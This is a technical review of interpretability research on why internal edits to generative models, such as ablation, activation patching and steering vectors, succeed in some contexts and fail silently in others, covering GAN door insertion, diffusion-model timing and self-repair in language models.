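# Why edits to a generative model's internal activity work in some contexts and fail silently in others

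## What an internal intervention is and how it can fail without notice

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list, called activations, to the next. An internal intervention, or edit, is a deliberate change to some of these activations during a run, while the input stays the same. Researchers use edits to find out which part of a network causes a behaviour. They also use them to steer a trained model towards a topic or manner without retraining it. Edits that work on some inputs often fail on others, although both uses assume they will carry over, and the usual test may not reveal the failure.

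### Ways of editing a network

We can split a generative model, a network that produces images or text, at any layer into h, everything before the split, and f, everything after it. An input x gives the activations r = h(x), and the output is f(r). *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used this split for generative adversarial networks, which turn a random vector into a picture. An edit replaces r with other activations but leaves x, h and f unchanged, so f determines how the edit affects the output, if at all.

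Researchers often intervene in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, at the residual stream. This is a running vector, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, so a vector that an experimenter adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative.

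Ablation removes a component's contribution. Let u be the activations under edit and s all the others at the cut, so the ordinary output is f(u, s). Zero ablation produces f(0, s). Bau and colleagues applied it to an image generator. In a layer of 512 units (a unit is one channel or neuron), they picked out 20 that tended to be active where the images had artefacts. Setting those 20 to zero lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14. Zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17.

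Zero is an arbitrary value, though. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that most networks do not normally produce it. The alternatives are to use the component's average over many inputs (mean ablation) or its value on another input (resample ablation). This choice affects the result. According to the review of recent work in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), so do the way the effect is measured and the set of inputs that supplies the replacement.

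Unit insertion is the opposite of ablation. It forces the units to a high constant k and produces f(k, s). Bau and colleagues set k to the units' average activation at places where the object to be inserted appeared. With door units, the same insertion could add a door to a building but not to the sky.

Activation patching copies a value from one run into another. If x′ is a second input and u′ the activations it gives at the same place, the patched output is f(u′, s). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component overwritten by its saved value, and measures how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large move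 suggests that the component deals with the landmark, rather than only with English or the fact that the answer is a place.

Steering adds a fixed direction v to the residual stream, multiplied by a strength α, and produces f(r + αv). *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built v from a pair of prompts with opposite properties, such as love and hate, by subtracting the activations of one from those of the other. A common later recipe, which *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) writes out, averages that difference over many pairs:

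v = mean of h(x₊) − mean of h(x₋)

where x₊ shows the desired behaviour and x₋ the undesired one. A patch at least writes a value that the model produced on some real input, even if its neighbours come from a different one. A steering vector is the same for every input, whatever is already in the stream.

### Why the same edit depends on the input

If f were a straight-line function, a given edit would change the output by the same amount every time. It is nothing of the kind. For a small edit δ, the change in output is roughly

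J(x) δ

where J(x), the Jacobian, is the table of slopes of f at the point r = h(x): one entry for each pair of an activation and an output, giving how fast the second moves with the first. Different inputs put the network at different points, with different slopes, so the same δ meets a different J(x) each time. For a steering vector the change is about α J(x) v. If J(x) v keeps its direction from one input to the next, the vector is reliable. Where J(x) v is near zero, nothing happens. It can also change sign: when a later layer multiplies two signals a and b, the slope with respect to a is b, and a negative b turns a push upwards into a push downwards.

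In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured how consistently an edit changes a model's output across contexts. Each edit steered the model with an SAE latent, a feature found by a tool that splits activations into many rarely active parts. Duan tested 300 latents in each of four language models and gave each latent a stability score, which compares the change in the model's output scores in each context with the average change. A latent that always moves the output the same way scores 1, and contexts where the effect reverses lower the score. Statistics available before any steering, such as how close a latent's direction is to those of other latents, predicted the stability score to a useful degree, but the best predictor differed between models. Duan uses the slope formula only to motivate those statistics, so the result fits the Jacobian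 account but doesn't test it directly.

An invented example shows what the slopes do. Suppose the last step of an image generator is

output = max(0, door + wall − 1)

where each signal is 0 or 1 on ordinary inputs, and an output of 1 means that a door appears. The door signal starts at 0, and the experimenter adds to it.

| Wall signal | Added to door | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
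| 0 | 2 | 1 |

The wall signal acts as a context gate. With a wall, the sum is already at the threshold, so anything added to the door signal passes through in full (a slope of 1). Without a wall, the sum is a full unit below the threshold, the slope is 0, and the same edit produces no door, even though no component removes or counteracts it. The failure is silent because the door signal is 1 in both runs, so an experimenter who checks only that the edit was applied sees success both times. The edit would also appear to work every time if all the test pictures had walls, and if only half did, its average effect would be 0.5, although its effect on each picture is either 1 or 0.

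Adding 2 produces a door with no wall. The edit is now strong enough to override the context, but it gives the door signal a value that no ordinary input produces, and the generator's rule about where doors belong no longer applies.

If signals can only be 0 or 1, the formula is a logical AND. Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to warn against reading too much into a null result. Restoring one of two missing inputs to an AND gate doesn't change the output because the other is still missing, and breaking one of two working inputs to an OR gate doesn't change it because the other is enough. In both cases the edited signal matters to the network, but editing it alone has no effect.

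The failed edit in the table also leaves the door signal at 1, so a door would appear if the picture had a wall. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such cases dormant behavioural changes, meaning edits that don't change the output in one set of contexts but do in others. Finding every such case would require testing every context, which they consider infeasible in practice.

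The slope formula is accurate only for small edits. In the last row of the table, the slope is 0, so the formula predicts no effect at any strength, yet an edit of 2 has one. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied this kind of error in attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from the slope instead of running the patch. If M(a) is a score read from the output when a component has activation a, the true effect of a patch that changes a by δ is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is the slope of M at a times δ. The leading error is ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the rates at which the slopes change. This error grows with the square of the edit, and when it is about as large as the estimate, the true effect can differ from the estimate in size or even in sign. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from the network downstream of the edited component.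 The curvature of the whole network exceeded that of the component by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so an experimenter can learn very little about how far to trust the estimate by inspecting the component.

Attention in a real transformer can behave like the closed gate. It moves information between tokens in proportions that range from 0 to 1. Near either end of that range, a small change barely shifts the proportion, so the slope is close to zero even where a full patch has a large effect. *AtP* (2024) found many components that the slope estimate had wrongly ranked as unimportant for this reason.

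A small edit can also grow as it passes through the model. In *Reflection Steering*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) held a text fixed, edited one layer of a reasoning model at a time, and compared the size of the change at the final layer with its size at the edit. At every strength they tried, the change had grown for 43 of 44 layers, and edits to early layers tended to grow most. These are absolute sizes, and the ordinary contents of the stream can also grow with depth, so the edit's influence may not have grown by the same factor. Still, the results make it unlikely that edits without visible effect have generally just faded away.

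### Four outcomes and the checks that miss them

An edit can be made exactly as planned and have no visible effect, as in the second row of the table. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an example from arithmetic. The carry from one column of a sum to the next can be read from the model's activations. Yet on 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries, patching activations from one problem into the other never produced the complete answer that a changed carry implies. The patches may have gone to the wrong places, or the model may not use a carry in the form that the experimenters assumed. A check at the edit site would miss the failure, because the new value is present there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a similar failure in steering, where a concept is present in the activations but not in a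 form that lines up with the output, and the steering vector has no effect.

Whether an intervention's effect is visible depends on the metric. Accuracy changes only when the answer switches between right and wrong. Probability can change by very different amounts for the same change in a word's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to the logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They put most trust in the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which changes more nearly in proportion to what the model's components add.

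In other cases the edit takes effect, but a later layer undoes it. The output looks as if the edit had never taken effect, so the experimenter has to trace the change through the layers to know which happened. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and attention heads that could do this by reading a signal from the residual stream and writing its negative, possibly only on some inputs. A measurement a few layers after the edit would miss the reversal, because the change is still present there. If a later layer compensates for an ablation, the experimenter may instead see a steady output and wrongly conclude that an important component was idle.

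An edit can also have a different effect from the one intended. When Bau and colleagues ablated the units responsible for windows in generated rooms, some windows shrank or became fewer, while others became similar-looking objects, such as paintings. Under a count of window pixels, these replacements would look like successful removals. Steering can fail more severely, by moving the behaviour in the opposite direction from the one intended. An average over a test set hides these reversals if enough other inputs move as intended.

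The hardest failure to catch is an edit that produces the right output by an unintended route. In the third row of the table, the door appears, so the edit passes a check of the output. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, report something similar in two language models. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change at the same layer, while vectors of natural length did almost nothing. The two settings were selected for strong steering, so they show that this happens but not how often.

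Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, give reason to doubt that measuring how unusual the edited activations look will reveal these failures. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so that they knew which successful edits relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance from the edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour identified those edits less accurately than chance. The pathways were artificial, however, and in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models the kind of reliance their test can detect appeared in at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits. A simpler precaution is to repeat the experiment with a random or unrelated direction as a control. *SteerCheck* (2026) treats a changed output alone as insufficient evidence that the labelled direction caused the change, and the 20 random units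 in the artefact experiment served the same purpose.

Four explanations could account for these failures, and more than one can be true of the same edit. The first is repair, in which later layers compensate for the change, as *The Hydra Effect* reported for ablated components. The second is standing opposition, in which a downstream component was already counteracting the signal before the edit. The third is misfit, in which one direction does not suit every input. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that a standard steering vector moves behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs. The fourth is an unnatural internal state, in which the edit creates a pattern of activations that ordinary inputs never produce, and the later layers respond in ways that reveal little about how they normally work.

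## Image generators: a door can be added to a wall but not to the sky

The door-and-wall formula in the previous section simplifies an experiment in which Bau and colleagues inserted door units into generated pictures of churches. They end their 2018 paper by asking why a door cannot be added to the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal.

The generators in the paper were Progressive GANs that produce images of churches, bedrooms and other scenes. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns by competing with a second network that is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real photographs. The photographs have no object labels, so anything the generator represents about doors or trees comes from the pixels. Most of the edits were to the fourth layer, which represents the picture as an 8-by-8 grid with 512 units at each location. Each location corresponds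 to a patch 32 pixels wide in the finished image.

### Matching units to objects

The generator produces the whole picture from this layer's activations, so they must contain the information that a door is present. Bau and colleagues wanted to know how the activations encode it. If the door depends mainly on a few units, switching those units on should add a door anywhere.

To find candidate units, they enlarged each unit's 8 by 8 map to the size of the image and marked the pixels where it exceeded a threshold. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the object it belongs to, marked the door pixels in the same image. The score for the match is the intersection over union (IoU):

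IoU = area that both mark / area that at least one marks

with both areas averaged over many generated images. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The threshold is the one that makes the unit's marks most informative about the object. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, even though the tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter.

Bau and colleagues also checked these labels against people's. For 201 of the 512 units in a living-room generator, most of the people who saw a unit's strongest examples chose the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those units, and raters accepted 149 of the labels. One of the five disagreements shows that a label based on the strongest examples can miss most of what a unit responds to. People called the unit "sofa" after seeing its 20 strongest images, but across 1,000 images it was mostly active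 on ceilings.

### Choosing 20 units by their effect

A unit can overlap with doors without helping to produce them, so the second stage tests for causation. It compares the picture after insertion with the picture after ablation. The average causal effect of a set of units is

δ = E[s(inserted)] − E[s(ablated)]

where s is 1 if the segmentation network finds the object at the edited location and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over random images and locations. The researchers also divided by how common the object is, so that they could compare rare objects with frequent ones.

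Objects tended to depend on several units at once, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units out of 512. Instead of searching through them, the method gives every unit a dial α between 0 and 1. If r is the unit's ordinary value and k its average value where the object is present, the two edits become

ablated value = (1 − α) r

inserted value = α k + (1 − α) r

At α = 0 the unit keeps its own value, and at α = 1 the edit replaces it completely. Gradient descent adjusts the 512 α values to raise δ, while a penalty keeps them low. Each α starts in proportion to its unit's IoU score. At the end, only the 20 units with the highest α values stay in the set. The researchers chose 20 by convention, to compare objects and generators on equal terms, and did not find that a door takes 20 units.

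### What ablation removes and what it only shrinks

Of the paper's edits, repairing visual artefacts comes closest to working everywhere. A person found 20 artefact units in about ten minutes by looking at the images on which each unit was most active. As the previous section reported, ablating these units brought the generated images closer to real ones on a standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance. People also judged the repaired image more realistic than the original in 72.4 per cent of comparisons, against 49.9 per cent when the researchers ablated 20 random units.

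However, Bau and colleagues measured the distance on 10,000 images selected because the artefact units were highly active, so the improvement is for pictures that had the fault. In a picture where those units are already near zero, the ablation changes very little, which is what a user would want. The edit also depends little on the rest of the scene, since it doesn't have to fit a new object into it.

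Removing whole objects gave more mixed results. In a conference-room generator, the researchers ablated a separate set of 20 units for each of five kinds of object and counted the pixels removed over 1,000 images. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as the conference-room chairs.

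Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on how far the generator has learnt to treat each object as optional. A conference room has chairs almost by definition, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the training photographs would rarely lack either. They did not test this hypothesis.

Furniture may instead survive ablation because many units represent it. In the study's living-room generator, 65 of the 512 fourth-layer units matched sofas. If a room's defining furniture occupies that many units, ablating 20 of them leaves most of the representation in place. Two findings in the follow-up paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), fit this explanation. The activity of one unit in a kitchen generator predicted a large window with 78.2 per cent accuracy, yet the generator often drew large windows while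 that unit was inactive, presumably because other units could also produce them. In a church generator, ablating the 20 units that best matched trees removed only 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels. Ablating every chair unit, instead of 20, would show whether chairs survive because they are spread over many units or because the rest of the scene brings them back.

In the tree experiment, where trees disappeared, the generator drew the walls and windows they had been hiding. It had evidently computed parts of the building that did not appear in the original image, so the finished image does not show everything a layer contains.

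### Doors on buildings, in trees and in the sky

For the door experiment in church scenes, Bau and colleagues set the 20 door units to their door values at one location in the 8 by 8 grid. The layer holds 32,768 numbers for each picture, and this edit changes 20 of them. The rest, including the 492 other units at the same location, still describe the original scene.

On buildings, those 20 numbers were often enough to add a door. The edit was identical every time, but each new door had a size, orientation, material and style that suited its building, so these details must have come from the unedited activations. Doors appeared most easily where there was already a window or brickwork. If there was already a door, the edit could make it larger, which also counts as adding door pixels.

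In most other places nothing appeared, and the researchers could not produce a door in trees or sky at all. This rules out the simplest version of their starting idea. A door depends on the door units, but also heavily on the rest of the layer. The successful edits look good because the unedited activations fit the door to its wall. The same dependence may make the other edits fail.

For the paper's supplement, the researchers inserted the door units at a sample of locations and measured how much every later layer changed. The change was small at layer 4, grew with depth and peaked at layer 12. This growth is not simply a result of later layers having larger activations (a problem with the language-model measurements of Hu and colleagues in the previous section), because the researchers divided the change in each channel by that channel's usual size. At layer 14, just before the image, the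 effect was larger for edits near buildings than for edits near trees or sky.

So the location of the edit affects how far its signal carries. In the main text, Bau and colleagues go further and write that a choice can be "vetoed later", which suggests that something downstream detects the misplaced door and removes it. The tracing doesn't establish this, because it measures the size of the change at each layer and ignores its direction. If a later component canceled the door signal, its own activity would change, and that would add to the total. The same curve could arise if nothing cancels the signal and the later layers amplify it less where there is no wall, which is the closed gate of the Jacobian account. To tell these apart, someone would have to find the later units that respond to the inserted door, hold them at their original values, and see whether a door then appears in the sky.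 Bau and colleagues did not do this, and they list the mechanism among their open questions.

The way the units were chosen is a further complication. Doors are rare in church scenes, so most of the picture would have been uninformative for the optimisation that set how strongly to edit each unit. It therefore used equal numbers of two kinds of location: places that already had a door, and places where a door would appear if all 512 units took their door values. A patch of sky entered the training data only if this complete override produced a door there. The final 20 units are thus the ones that work best where doors are possible. Another set might work in the sky, but the procedure would have been unlikely to find it.

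The filter also provides a clue about what blocks the door, though the paper does not pursue it. If even the complete override usually fails in the sky, the other units at that location cannot be the obstacle, because the override replaces them too. The obstacle would have to lie in the neighbouring locations, which the later layers combine with the edited one. This remains a guess, because the paper does not report how often the override failed.

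The 2020 follow-up removes part of the worry that the result depends on how the units were chosen. This time Bau and colleagues picked the 20 units by their overlap with doors, without causal optimisation. They forced each unit to a level that it exceeds only 1 per cent of the time, at every grid location in 10,000 images, for 640,000 insertions in all. Doors were again easiest to add on top of an existing window and "nearly impossible" to add in trees or sky. The result therefore holds for two ways of choosing units. Both ways still identify door units from doors in ordinary places, though, since the generator draws doors nowhere else. Bau and colleagues conclude that the network has learnt a computational structure that prevents nonsensical pictures, but they did no new tracing to identify its components.

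### The same question in diffusion models

A GAN produces its picture in one pass. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, usually guided by a text prompt, and runs the same network at every step. Anyone editing its activity therefore has to choose which steps to change as well as which part of the network. Later steps also process the edited result, as they do in language models that write by denoising.

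Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, tested whether the timing of an edit matters. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on the activations of Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, near the start, middle and end of 50 denoising steps. They edited the narrowest part of the network, where the picture is again an 8 by 8 grid.

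One task was to confine an object to a chosen quarter of the image. The edit added the object's SAE latents inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. A segmentation model then located the centre of the object in the finished image. The task used ten objects, including a door, and chance performance was 0.25. The other task was to give the whole image a style, such as a cartoon look, by adding one latent at every location. The edit counted as a success if a separate image-and-text model gave the image any higher score for similarity to the style.

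| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Change to the image from the style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.385 |
| Final | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.114 |

The last column shows a standard measure of perceptual difference. Early style edits changed the picture most, but they mainly rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style.

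The layout results show that an activation can carry information about the outcome before the outcome is settled. Tinaz and colleagues could use the activations from the first step to predict roughly where the objects would end up, and at that stage they could still move them. By the middle of the run, the predictions had nearly stopped improving and the edits mostly failed. In one failure, which resembles the windows that turned into paintings, the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left of a picture, where there was a teacup. The book stayed where it was, and the teacup became a book.

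The table does not compare the stages on equal terms. The layout edits were ten times as strong in the early stage as in the middle one, so weakness may explain some of the middle-stage failures, though probably not all, since the middle edits were strong enough to distort the image. For the style task, the researchers chose their latents from the middle stage and then looked for the nearest equivalents in the other two, which gives the middle an advantage. They also suspect that part of the signal bypasses the edit, because the model has skip connections around the narrow layer and, at each step, makes a second prediction without the prompt, which they did not edit. This would explain why early edits had to be so strong.

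Tinaz and colleagues varied when and where they made an edit, but not how well the object suited the scene. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) did vary this in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, though they changed the prompt rather than the activations. They began with a neutral prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched partway through generation to one that added a concept, and asked a vision-language model whether the concept was visible in the image. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models, with 100 random starts for each.

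Concepts that suited the scene could usually be added later in the generation process. In Stable Diffusion XL, one of the models, the switch to a person in medical scrubs had to come earlier for a street than for a hospital, while the reverse was true for a suit. A horse in a living room had to be added sooner than a cat. If the switch came too late, the picture came out almost as if the prompt had not changed, even though the new prompt was in force for every remaining step. Context therefore determines how late an object can be added, as well as whether it can be added at all. However, the judge could have the same bias as the generator and overlook a faint horse indoors more readily than a faint cat. Four different judges gave closely matching results for animals, but all four may have that bias.

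The two studies seem to disagree about style. Sammani and colleagues found that style was one of the first things to become fixed, whereas Tinaz and colleagues had most success with style in the middle of the run. Their methods differ enough to explain much of this. A prompt switched early remains in effect until the end, so it also covers the middle steps, whereas an early activation edit stops before them. Sammani and colleagues also required the style to be recognisable, which is a stricter test than counting any rise in similarity.

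Tinaz and colleagues' model and Stable Diffusion XL both use an older design with skip connections. Many recent generators are diffusion transformers, which Tinaz and colleagues expected to be free of the leakage problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited three of these in *D-Scope*. They added one SAE direction to the region of a chosen object at every denoising step, in 1,000 cases such as turning a dress red or opening an umbrella. In half of them, the prompt specified a competing attribute, such as a green dress. On average, the region moved towards the target in every configuration they tried. The best configurations achieved 86 per cent of the gain from a reference direction that they computed from the activations of the desired image itself. Colour and texture were easier to change than an object's state or shape.

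These averages are biased in the method's favor. For each case, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths and kept the one with the highest score, and the scoring model had also helped to select the direction. The best of ten attempts will often show some gain even if the direction is useless, and the benchmark doesn't include a random direction to measure that gain. Two of the three generators also finish in a single step, so there is no choice of which step to edit.

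Every case in the benchmark changes an object that is already in the picture, so none tests adding an object where it doesn't belong, such as a door in the sky. None of these three studies traced a failed edit through the later layers to find what stopped it. For diffusion models, there is good evidence that the stage of the run and the surrounding scene affect what an intervention can do, but the mechanism that Bau and colleagues asked about in 2018 is still unidentified.

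## The view that later layers repair the change

An ablation or a steering vector may have little effect because later layers respond to it and restore much of what it changed. Most of the evidence for this comes from language models, where researchers can measure what each component adds to the output.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first clear case of such repair while looking for every attention head that helps GPT-2 Small with one simple task, as they report in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt says that Mary and John went to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three heads, which the researchers named name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The model's score on the task is the right name's logit minus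 the wrong name's, and it averaged 3.56.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all the name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to copy. The score fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to write the answer, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential ones backup name movers. In ordinary runs, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two attended mainly to the wrong name.

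Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step. A network trained this way benefits from having substitutes for the parts that are switched off.

### The Hydra effect

Later layers can repair a change even without dropout training. The experiments in *The Hydra Effect* used a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. The model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers ablated one whole layer at a time, replacing the layer's output at the last token with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

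"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit moves when the layer is ablated and later layers are free to respond. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of their input. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

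The MLP layers, which process each token separately, also responded. Some of them normally lower the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the response. By that depth, however, almost all of the response came from MLP layers lowering the logit less, rather than from attention layers making up for the lost contribution.

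A toy model in the paper shows why these two responses are easy to confuse. Let the output be

y = x + f(x, u)

where u is the input and x is a component that equals u in an ordinary run. An ablation sets x to 0. If f is always −x (erasure), y is 0 with or without the ablation. If f is 0 while x = u, and u otherwise (self-repair), y is u with or without it. The ablation has no effect in either case, but only in the self-repair case does a substitute switch on. In the erasure case the opposition was there before the edit, which is how *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) accounts for much apparent self-repair.

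### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow tasks, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated individual heads in several families of models while they processed ordinary text, up to a million tokens of it. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

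self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the logit is that of the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On the tokens where a head contributed most, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, in every model. It was rarely complete.

Some of it appeared where no later component could have produced it, after ablations in the very last layer. The cause was layer normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a number S, proportional to the stream's length, before the model reads off the logits. A useful head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. S falls to S′, and the normalisation enlarges whatever is left:

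change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If S/S′ is 1.02 and the correct word leads a rival by 10 logits, the first term adds 0.2 to the lead. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent to get a meaningful average. Still, it means that part of what looks like repair is just the effect of rescaling. Zero-ablating a helpful head can reduce the stream's norm so much that the correct logit rises.

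The other mechanism involves a small number of neurons in the final MLP layer that normally subtract from the logit the head raises. When the head is removed, they subtract less. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Which neuron compensated most varied from case to case. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

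Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause. When a head is ablated, the model may compensate on one token, hardly respond on the next, and overcorrect on another, so that it does better without the head. For some heads with a large direct effect, that effect was almost unrelated to the damage from ablating them. An experimenter who tested one of these heads on a handful of prompts could reach almost any conclusion about its importance. They also warn that an ablation may create activations that no input would produce, and that some apparent repair may be a side effect of this.

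They offer one speculative reason why repair might happen anyway. If each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the stream, a later head will do a job that an earlier one has left undone. In support of this, they found that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small copied names when given the stream that the name movers normally receive. However, the heads that handle basic copying of repeated text did not seem to have substitutes.

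### Telling repair from redundancy

An ablation can also leave a model's answer unchanged because the model had more support for that answer than it needed. Suppose two heads each add 3 logits to the right answer, which leads its rival by 5. Removing one head cuts the lead to 2, so the model still answers correctly without any compensation. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from repair, in which another component changes its output after the edit and the lead recovers. To tell them apart, an experimenter can ablate the component while holding the others at their outputs from the unedited run, and check whether the damage is greater than when the others can respond.

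Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did this on the same name task. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and accounted for the loss as

H = D − R − B − N

where D is the direct contribution that the ablation removes and H is the loss that remains at the output. R is the relief from heads that normally suppress the answer, B is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, ablating ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which B supplied 0.51 and R supplied 0.32.

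In six Pythia models of different sizes, they then picked the heads that accounted for most of the helpful response and fixed their outputs at the answer position to the unedited values. The suppressing heads could still respond. All values are in logits, and a negative loss means the right name's lead grew.

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss, heads free to respond | Loss, backup heads held |
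|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 |

The loss grew in every model, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation. The backup heads also changed in a way that helped. In the three largest models, however, most of the effect of the removal still reached the output, so an experimenter who finds strong repair in a small model cannot assume it in a large one.

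The result doesn't show that these heads exist to provide backup. Gupta and colleagues selected them by how much they changed, so they could have included a head that normally opposes the answer and opposed it less after the ablation. When the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the backup heads' input, the backup heads hardly responded. They seem to react to wider changes in the computation, which fits poorly with the simplest version of Rushing and Nanda's proposal, where a later head directly reads whether an earlier one has done the job.

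### A signal that the model computes again

The experiments above all remove something. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) inserted a false signal, which is closer to steering, and followed it through the layers of LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models. These models start with a response made up entirely of masks, or blank tokens, and fill them in over a series of steps. The input contains no explicit measure of progress, but probes, small networks trained to read a quantity from activations, could estimate the share of the response already filled in from a single token's activations. In LLaDA, the probes explained more than half of the variation in that share at every layer.

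To change this internal estimate, Rulli and colleagues divided progress into 100 stages and averaged the activations at each stage over many texts, separately for every layer. Averaging removes most of what is particular to a text and keeps what the stage has in common. The edit then swaps one average for another:

edited activation = h − μ(current stage) + μ(target stage)

where h is the ordinary activation and μ is the average for a stage. In a response that is 30 per cent complete, for example, the edit could insert the signal for 80 per cent.

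At layer 29 of LLaDA's 32 layers, the swap worked as intended. A later target made the model more confident in its predictions, and an earlier one made it less confident. Random vectors of the same length had no consistent effect on confidence and changed the predictions about half as much as the swap did. In early layers, the swap generally had no more effect than a random vector.

To find the reason, the researchers made the swap at layer 6 and compared the probes' readings in every later layer with those from an unedited run. Except for extreme targets, the gap narrowed with depth and had almost disappeared by the last blocks. When the target was a finished response, how long the edit lasted depended on how much of the response was already there. Early in the process, when most tokens were still masks, the false reading lasted until layer 31, but near the end it faded within a few layers.

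Rulli and colleagues conclude that the models compute their progress several times at different depths, which would explain why early edits fail. An edit doesn't change the share of masks in the input, so if later layers estimate that share again from the tokens, each new estimate pulls the signal back towards the true value. This can happen without any component detecting an error. If all later layers relied on a single early estimate, a false value would reach the output. Suppose, for illustration, that every layer removes a fifth of the error. An edit at layer 6 passes through 25 more layers by layer 31, which leaves 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4 per cent, of the error. An edit at layer 29 passes through only two more, which leaves 64 per cent. By the same reasoning, an edit should last longer if it changes something that the model works out only once.

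The probe readings probably exaggerate the recovery. The probes were less accurate in the deepest layers, and an inaccurate probe tends to give readings near the average, which would narrow the gap even if the false signal remained. The last layer also represents progress in a direction almost unrelated to the one that most other layers share. The weak effect of early edits on the output is better evidence of recovery because it does not depend on the probes. Rulli and colleagues have not identified the components that make the new estimates.

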